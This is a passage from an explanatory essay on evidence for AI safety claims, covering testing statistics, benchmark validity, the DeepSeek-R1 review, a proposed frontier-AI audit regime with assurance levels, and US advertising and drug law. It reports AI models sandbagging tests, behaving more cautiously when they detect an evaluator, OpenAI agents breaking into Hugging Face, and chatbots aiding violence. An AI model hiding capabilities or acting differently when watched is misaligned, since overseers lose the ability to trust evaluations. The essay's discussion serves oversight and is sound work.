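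| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them | Failures that rate would cause in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Three thousand tests without a failure can't rule out a million failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, which is one reason a company might be tempted to call that failure a glitch and leave it out.

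The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If testers write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 tests but perhaps not much more information than 100 would give them, and the bound for 100 tests is 3%.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are of a kind the testers never tried, such as very long ones with a suicidal user. The tests provide no information about these conversations, so the chatbot could fail in all of them. That would be 10 million failures in a billion conversations, and no number of additional tests of the same kind would lower that figure. Attackers make such failures more common because they look for whatever the testers missed.

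When a test does produce some failures, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so if another model gets 87, there may be no statistical reason to call it better. To detect a real difference of four points reliably, an evaluator would need about 1,250 questions for each model, or fewer if both models answered the same ones.

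### How well benchmarks meet the standards

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest check of the tests themselves in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 16% of these papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

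Careless sampling was another problem, with 12% of the benchmarks taking their questions only from datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little evidence of how well the model handles harder numbers.

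These percentages describe academic benchmarks of every kind, most of which tested abilities such as reasoning and programming. The review left out tests that companies had released without peer review, and those tests might be better or worse. Each paper had only one main reviewer, and when a second reviewer examined 46 of the papers, the two agreed only moderately.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order. For benchmarks of bias, of refusal of harmful requests and of the ability to detect unsafe content, the rankings often had little or no relation to each other. Some pairs of benchmarks ranked the models in roughly opposite orders.

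Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias test, can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. A typical question describes John and Maria going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A sexist model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model, so a company could announce that its model had become less biased when it had only become better at reasoning.

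Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. "Bias" may cover several separate problems, in which case good tests of each would disagree. Agreement also depends on which benchmarks are compared. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found heavy overlap among the eight they studied. And some tests work well. Desai and colleagues confirmed that a benchmark for excessive caution, which counts how often a model refuses harmless requests, measured something different from ability. But a reader who sees only a "safety score" can't tell which kind of test produced it.

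### DeepSeek-R1 and peer review

In September 2025, *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, the company's researchers toned down language that made the model sound human and added detail about its training data and safety. *Nature* published their exchanges with the referees alongside the paper.

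The published safety assessment is fairly candid. Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as "moderate", about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warn that users can trick it into giving plans for making explosives. In their supplementary results, R1 scored 89% with DeepSeek's filter and 35% without it on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The researchers attribute much of the weakness to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, but the difference still matters a great deal because anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter.

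Peer review left important gaps. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders could copy its method but couldn't repeat its work exactly. A researcher in AI governance objected in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* that the safety tests were fixed sets of questions, whereas a real attacker keeps changing tactics. The paper also appeared eight months after R1's release, so the review helped readers judge a release decision that the company had already made. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times.

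### New guidance for evaluators

Governments have started to write down what good AI testing involves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public bodies that study AI testing. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In July 2026 it issued *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide advises them to define what they want to measure before they start, check whether they have enough test questions, and compare automatic grading with human judgment on a representative sample. ISED adds that evaluators should describe their methods, state the limits of their results and disclose any conflict of interest.

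This advice is sensible, but it covers only part of the problem. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the network left out, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Many of the most important safety claims are about these things. An evaluator could follow all of the network's advice and still lack an agreed way to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

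### Science is too slow

Critics can find some support in the record of Michaels' own agency. He told Congress that OSHA takes seven years on average to issue a rule, and that its rule on silica dust, which causes lung disease, took 19. AI companies replace their models every few months. If each model's safety report had to wait for a journal's peer review, it would often come out after people had stopped using the model.

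But much of OSHA's delay comes from the procedure for making rules, and some of it from deliberate obstruction. Michaels describes a plan by tobacco company advisers to raise enough scientific questions to keep the agency busy for two or three years. Most of the standards for a safety claim, by contrast, take little time to meet. A company can write down its threshold in an afternoon, and a computer can calculate a confidence interval in less than a second. Outside experts can review a test method once, and the company can then use it on several models.

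Replication takes time. A company can gain some of that time by releasing a product to a few thousand people first and widening access as evidence builds up. This works for common and limited harms, provided that the early users know they are part of a trial, but not if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

### Some trials are impossible

Nobody can run a trial of an engineered epidemic. Testing also cannot practically confirm that failures are very rare, since a company would need three billion tests without a failure to support a claim of one failure in a billion uses. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that ordinary testing could not confirm the failure rates people expect of flight-control software, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how engineers design and check the software.

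AI developers can't yet rely on design in the same way, because they don't write a model's behaviour line by line, but they can make a smaller claim. A company that can't show that its model would never help cause an epidemic may be able to show that the model failed at several steps needed to make a biological weapon. It can then explain why it thinks those steps matter, so that biologists can challenge its reasoning.

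Companies sometimes also describe ordinary harms as too complex to measure. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviewed two software specialists, Monperrus and Stenqvist, who reject this. They are building simulated patients with conditions such as psychosis or an eating disorder, who talk to a chatbot for up to 100 exchanges. A chatbot may respond well to the first mention of suicide but give in as the patient keeps pushing, and a single-question test would miss this. To check the method, they plan to run it on known cases of harm and see whether clinicians agree with its scores. They hope to sell this testing as a service and had not yet validated it with clinicians when they spoke to Frances, but their plan shows that a harm's complexity can be a reason to start measuring it.

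### Openness helps attackers

Defenders of self-regulation are right that a good test of a dangerous ability can help attackers. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers train new models on text from the internet, and a model trained on the questions will score too well.

ISED's answer is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The developer may need all of it to fix the problem. Governments and other trusted bodies can see sensitive material under suitable controls. The public gets the purpose of the test, an outline of the method, the results and their uncertainty, and an account of how the evaluators built and checked their questions. The evaluators hold back the dangerous questions, the successful attacks and enough of the test set to catch a model that has memorised the rest.

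A company can meet most of the standards while withholding sensitive details. It can announce its threshold, its number of trials and its failures without telling anyone how to make a weapon. But the public can't check the withheld parts for itself. For those parts to be challenged, someone outside the company has to read them in private, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report, and the public has to decide how far to trust that reader.

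## The case for independent audit with confidential access

Supporters of confidential audit want the auditor who sees a company's confidential material to be a trained professional who follows published rules and can lose the right to practise for breaking them. The fullest plan is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published in January 2026. Brundage had worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, quotes him as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

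Auditors would still be needed if companies published more evidence, because readers can't see what a company left out. If a company runs 20 tests and publishes only the one it passed, an auditor with access to its logs can see the other 19.

Brundage and colleagues also expect more of the important evidence to become secret. A company may restrict its most dangerous models to its own staff or a few customers, and it may say less about its safeguards once criminals start studying them. Outsiders will also learn less from a model's answers if the model can deliberately do badly on a test.

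Much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret anyway. Few parents could tell from a table of laboratory results whether a chatbot had given a novice real help with growing a virus.

A drawback of confidential audits is that only the few people with access can catch mistakes in a company's evidence, whereas any expert could catch them if the evidence were published. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to document their work well enough for a second auditor with the same access to repeat it.

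### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the maker of the chatbot for teenagers hires an auditor, and they begin with a contract that sets the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of the company's systems, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared this list with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found that it covered every seriously harmful incident involving a frontier system. The list omits slow social changes, such as workers losing skills, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions. If the company wants to exclude a risk, the final report must mention the exclusion and the reason.

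The auditor then picks the claims to verify and the standards to apply. One claim might be that the chatbot encourages self-harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The standards come from the law, good industry practice and the company's own safety policy. The auditor writes down what would count as a pass before seeing any results.

Next, the auditor asks for access to systems, records and staff. It might want a version of the chatbot with the teen filter switched off, to see what would happen if the filter failed. It might also ask for users' complaints, the minutes of the meeting that set the release date, and an hour with the engineer who ran the March test. The interview could matter most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million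 documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

To protect secrets, the auditor can work in the chatbot company's offices or on a laptop that the company issues and monitors. Companies already do something similar in mergers, when a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files but stays out of decisions in which it could misuse them. Brundage and colleagues think that if the chatbot company refuses a request without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

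The auditor chooses its own tests and runs them where the company can't watch. The company promises not to train its models on the test questions. The auditor can also repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it gets the same results, and check that the model being tested is the one customers use.

A model might still behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer showed that they had recognised the user. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such sampling can't reveal new problems before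 they happen, so an auditor would need deliberate tests as well.

The company sees a draft of the report and can correct factual errors, but it can't rewrite the conclusion. For example, if the auditor counted a reply as encouraging self-harm when the chatbot was quoting a poem the user asked about, the company can show the full conversation. The auditor records the company's objections and its own answers, and an arbitrator settles disputes that would otherwise hold up the report.

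The auditor's report includes the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning, along with any reservations and recommended repairs. The company's board receives the whole report, as do regulators in some cases. The public gets a summary and a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. That statement helps readers trust a summary from which the company has removed details, but only if the auditor is free to withhold the statement.

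An audit's conclusions expire when the product changes significantly. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing factors, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor settings that the company can change quickly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should invalidate a certificate.

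### Why auditors should examine the whole company

An accurate audit of the March chatbot could still give the wrong impression of the company. The company may have a more capable model that only its staff use, or a version with fewer restrictions for a business partner. Loosening the filter or letting the chatbot remember past conversations could also make the product more dangerous, even if the model stays the same.

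Parts of a system that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. A chatbot may refuse to plan a crime but help with the same crime when the user splits it into innocent-looking questions across several conversations. Good protection on the public website is of little use if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without filters. By the time Brundage and colleagues wrote, research secrets had already been stolen from at least two frontier AI companies.

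An auditor who checks one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the rest makes an "abstraction error". To avoid such errors, auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Hardware usage records can expose a training run that nobody mentioned, and interviews can show whether the safety team has ever managed to delay a release. Brundage made the same case for auditing organisations in April 2026, in an interview for the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, *Scaling Laws*).

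This makes the audit more useful but its conclusion harder to test. It is fairly easy to see how a claim like "fewer than 1 such reply in 10,000 conversations" could be false, but "this company manages its risks well" rests on both measurements and judgments about people, which auditors have no standard method for combining. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs research.

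### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level, from 1 to 4. A higher level means that the auditor has better grounds for its conclusion, even if it concludes that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can rule out | Feasible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents and interviews, over weeks or a few months | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Yes, with early examples by the end of 2025 |
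| 2: moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs and computing records; full safety documents; staff from several departments, over months | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Careless practices and selective reporting in the areas examined | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
| 3: high | Every model, the training data and any decision or process, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very difficult; perhaps early 2027 |
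| 4: very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware at short notice and several independent audit teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in the cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | No; perhaps late 2027 |

An auditor at level 1 or 2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work but would probably miss a careful fraud. Suppose it draws 60 of a company's 1,000 test records at random. If somebody has falsified 5% of the records, the auditor has less than a 5% chance (about 0.95⁶⁰) of missing them all. But if somebody has falsified only the one record that matters, the auditor has a 94% chance of missing it.

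At levels 3 and 4, the auditor also has to establish that the company hasn't hidden anything important. One method is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work the company can explain. Suppose the chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in three months and the company accounts for 97% of them. The unexplained 3% is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a training run three times the size at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. An auditor would need much more precise accounts to rule out a secret model.

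Level 4 borrows from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI, since neither government would take the other's word. The records inspectors would need as proof may also reveal military or commercial secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it mathematically proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data, but such proofs still take too much computing to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a related approach, in which special hardware hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

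### Level 1 for all, level 2 for the leaders

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, by which they mean a company whose models are no more than about a year behind the best. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leaders. They suggest that the leaders could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

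Level 1 is a modest minimum, because the auditor still relies on the company for most of what it knows and its conclusions soon go out of date. But outside evaluators could already do this work, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports are early examples. If customers or governments demanded level 3 now, they would probably get level 1 audits labeled as level 3.

Level 2 better fits the conflict of interest described earlier. A company under pressure to release a product is more likely to choose convenient tests or omit an awkward result than to forge its records. An auditor who reads the logs and repeats some of the tests has a good chance of noticing either. Level 2 isn't enough for catastrophic risks, where one hidden failure could matter enormously.

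The plan also does little about models that anyone can download. Once thousands of people have their own copies of DeepSeek's R1, an auditor can't certify the filters they use or withdraw the model when a certificate expires. Brundage and colleagues mostly leave such models aside.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine AI companies and that governments supervise the auditors. They doubt that most governments doing the audits themselves could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all the oversight of AI.

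The proposed body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation if they did it badly. The government would have final approval of the standards. As a non-profit, the body could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing to prevent either industry from capturing it. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members.

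The body could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reached the same conclusion. This would be expensive, but it is the most direct way to test whether an auditor's judgment is reliable.

The PCAOB's record shows that auditors need inspection, but also that inspection guarantees little. In 2023, after two decades of inspecting auditors, PCAOB staff found that 46% of the audits they inspected lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky.

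Beneath this body, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with a basic qualification in AI, auditing and ethics, and specialist qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical jobs on an audit. California's new law is a step in this direction. It provides for the state to certify AI checkers by 2028, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further by proposing a body that would fund evaluators as well as accredit them, which would address the problem of companies paying their own evaluators.

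Some commercial auditors want to be supervised too. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, asked who would audit the AI auditors in a Fortune commentary about the White House accord (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). The question is fair, even though her firm could benefit from accreditation rules that kept out less qualified competitors.

### Protection for testers and demand for audits

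An auditor who publishes bad news could be sued by a much richer company. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore decline to audit the most dangerous systems, where the public most needs them. They propose a legal "safe harbour" for people who test in good faith, follow agreed rules and handle sensitive information responsibly. It would also stop companies from closing a researcher's account for legitimate testing. The protection has to be narrow, because a law that shielded both the developer and the auditor could leave an injured user with nobody to sue. Companies can use their contracts and terms of service to promise not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation.

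Auditors also need customers, and insurers could create demand by charging audited companies less or refusing to cover the others. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies, but many exclusions need a regulator's approval. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on these requests quickly, because a business that knows its insurance won't cover a chatbot's mistakes has a reason to buy an audited chatbot. Investors might also insist on audits. Brundage told Kahn that if an AI company went public without having its risks audited, shareholders could sue after an accident that sank the share price.

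Governments are large customers and could require an audit at a stated level before buying AI for hospitals or the armed forces. But some developers have no customers who could demand an audit. Safe Superintelligence, for example, is a start-up that plans to build a very advanced AI before releasing any products. Insurers are also poor judges of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues therefore accept that the law may have to require audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes how three American states have begun to prepare for this.

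### Cost, scarce auditors and box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing, and most start-ups would be exempt because their models are too far behind the frontier. Automation may make audits cheaper.

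However, the estimates could be too low. In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Stan, that investigation used $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. Computing alone therefore cost as much as the estimate for a typical level 1 audit.

Audits may be harder to staff than to fund. Auditing AI takes technical skill and an understanding of how organisations work, and AI companies pay very well for people who have both. Brundage's answer, as he told Kahn, is to build "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. Former employees of an AI company could join for narrow technical tasks without leading the audit. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a job it doesn't understand. By that more demanding standard, few organisations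 could audit a frontier company today.

Politics could further shrink the pool of evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

The trade association NetChoice raises a more basic objection to compulsory audits. It argues that a bill requiring them set no audit method, no standards for auditors to apply and no way to certify auditors, and that no credible system exists to supply these. Brundage and colleagues largely agree about the present state of auditing, but they argue that customers, insurers and investors can create demand for audits while the standards develop, and that this demand should grow no faster than the supply of competent auditors. This is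 a good argument for phasing in a legal requirement, but it doesn't help much with a company that would rather wait indefinitely for the standards.

Even with standards, audits could become a formality. Companies learn to satisfy checklists, and a checklist for AI may be out of date by the time it is finished. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit, letting the methods change, and leaving auditors free to investigate anything suspicious. But this flexibility also makes room for lax auditors, and companies could shop around for one, so the proposed inspections are essential to the plan.

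Any auditor is limited by the quality of the tests available. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build a test that reliably measures what its designers intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its self-harm test exactly as described, but if the test measures the risk poorly, the verified result means very little.

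Companies can also ignore a good audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change what companies do (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, auditors can recommend repairs and report to the board but can't stop a release.

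### AVERI and the first year

On the day the paper appeared, Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, although Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions pilot audits with companies.

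AVERI has interests of its own. One of its funders, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI products and would gain if audits became common. Several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage says that no donor provides most of its money.

AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. It requires evaluators to disclose information such as possible conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a much more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when a company should let auditors see how it trained a model. His colleague Sean McGregor has built BenchRisk, a tool for rating the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it on a company's private tests and report their quality without revealing the questions.

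Other groups are working on the technology for the higher levels. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to it. The recap, *AViD Workshop 2026*, lists zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and physical sensors among the topics.

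Companies have moved faster on access than on standards. The embedded evaluators who joined Anthropic in autumn 2026 can see much more than a level 1 auditor would, but in September Krywko reported that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit of an AI company. The six companies that promised the White House an external auditor by the end of December can therefore keep that promise with very different audits. One could hire a firm to test a single chatbot for three weeks, while another could open its logs and meetings to inspectors for a year.

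## The case for making scrutiny a legal duty

A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can choose the auditor, narrow the contract and decline to renew it after a bad report. Supporters of a legal duty object that this scrutiny depends on the company's goodwill. They argue that the company will be most tempted to end the audits when the evidence is unfavourable, which is when outsiders most need to see it.

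One economic argument is that no law is necessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if sellers can cheaply prove how good their products are, buyers should take silence as a bad sign. The maker of the best product publishes its proof. The maker of the second best then has to publish too, or buyers will assume its product is no better than the worst, and the same pressure applies to each remaining maker in turn. By this reasoning, buyers would infer that a chatbot company had a poor product if it refused an audit.

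Shoppers don't seem to reason like this. The economist Alan Mathios studied sales of salad dressing before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States in 1994. Before the change, all the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the high-fat ones did not. If shoppers had assumed that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, they would have learned little from compulsory labels. But sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the labels appeared. A missing AI audit is even harder to interpret, because the company may have a good reason for secrecy.

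The law can respond by demanding evidence for the claims a company chooses to make, or by requiring scrutiny whether or not the company makes any claims.

### Advertising substantiation

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. In 1972 the FTC applied it to Un-Burn, a Pfizer lotion advertised as anaesthetising the nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC dismissed the case but set a rule that it still uses. An advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it, even if the claim turns out to be true.

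How much evidence makes a basis reasonable depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the harm if the claim is false
- the benefit if it is true
- the cost of getting evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

For a slogan like "safe for teenagers", most of these factors support requiring strong evidence. A false claim could contribute to a suicide, and a large developer can easily afford 30,000 test conversations. The last factor is harder to apply because experts still disagree about how to test whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

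For claims about health and safety, the FTC usually asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The company's own staff can do this work. An advertiser that mentions its evidence must meet a higher standard. If it says "clinically proven", for example, it needs proof that would satisfy scientists in the relevant field.

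### POM Wonderful and its trials

POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, advertised that its products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of three medical conditions. It had spent more than $35 million on research, so it had some evidence.

| Condition | Study that POM relied on | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 19 patients, of whom 10 drank the juice for a year; their artery walls became about 30% thinner | No placebo; a later trial of 289 people found no significant difference after 18 months |
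| Prostate cancer | 46 men who had already had treatment; a warning sign in their blood rose more slowly | No control group |
| Erectile dysfunction | 53 men, who took both juice and a placebo at different times | The result narrowly missed statistical significance |

POM kept advertising the 30% result after the larger trial failed to confirm it. In 2013 the FTC ruled that 36 of the company's advertisements and promotional items were deceptive. It barred POM from making further claims about disease unless at least two randomised controlled trials supported them.

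In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that POM's advertising was deceptive. It let the FTC require one randomised trial but struck down its blanket requirement for two. The First Amendment gives truthful advertising some protection, and the FTC had not shown why one large, well-run trial could never be enough.

An AI developer that advertised a good score on a small test and left out a bad score on a larger one would be repeating POM's mistake. It could fix this by making a weaker claim instead of running another expensive study. But no court has yet decided what evidence a developer needs before calling its chatbot safe, and the randomised trials used to test juice are a poor model for testing a product that attackers are trying to break.

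### Safety claims about AI in court

Texas provided an early example of how this law might apply to AI. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records and advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the company would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support that figure. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In 2024 Pieces agreed to explain how it calculated such numbers, but denied that it had broken the law.

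The claims about ChatGPT now in dispute are much broader. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "lying to Iowans" by claiming that ChatGPT was safe.

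The states' suits against OpenAI rest on state consumer protection laws, according to *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved claims about children's safety on its platforms. That settlement shows that such cases can be expensive, but it is not evidence that OpenAI misled anyone, and the states still have to prove their allegations.

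OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. Saying that no system is perfect is a fair defence if the company never promised perfection. But calling its protections "industry-leading" is another safety claim, and a court could ask what evidence OpenAI had for it.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is at an earlier stage. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on it at the end of September, after news of AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) revealed that the agency had sent both companies civil subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials as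 well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't establish wrongdoing. But it already gives the FTC leverage that a voluntary evaluator lacks, because a company that refuses has to justify the refusal to a judge.

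### What advertising law leaves out

The substantiation rule applies only when a company makes a claim. A developer that released a dangerous model without calling it safe would not have to show the FTC any evidence of safety, although other laws might still apply. Strict enforcement could even encourage companies to publish less.

The rule also protects customers better than bystanders. A parent who chose a chatbot because of a false safety claim has clearly been deceived. It is less clear that a risk report written for specialists counts as advertising, or that it misleads consumers when the people at risk never bought the product.

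Enforcement usually comes late too. The Pfizer rule requires companies to have evidence before they make a claim, but the FTC often finds out that a company had none only after people complain. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it orders the company to stop and seeks penalties if the company disobeys. States can often seek penalties straight away, and Iowa's law allows up to $40,000 per violation, but neither federal nor state penalties would help much after a catastrophe.

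### The 1962 drug amendments

American drug law once had a similar problem. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. However, the drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days.

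In September 1960 the FDA gave one of these applications to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. It was for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where the company had only given samples to doctors, supposedly for research.

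Congress amended the law in October 1962 so that silence from the FDA no longer counted as approval. A company also had to show that its drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. This put the burden of proof on the maker, so a company could no longer sell a drug if its studies were too weak to show whether it worked.

The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of the ineffective ones for years, so neither professional judgment nor competition had reliably removed them.

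### Current laws and bills

No law in the table below goes as far as the drug amendments. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The other laws and bills are about advanced AI.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Who checks, and with what access | Penalty or other sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
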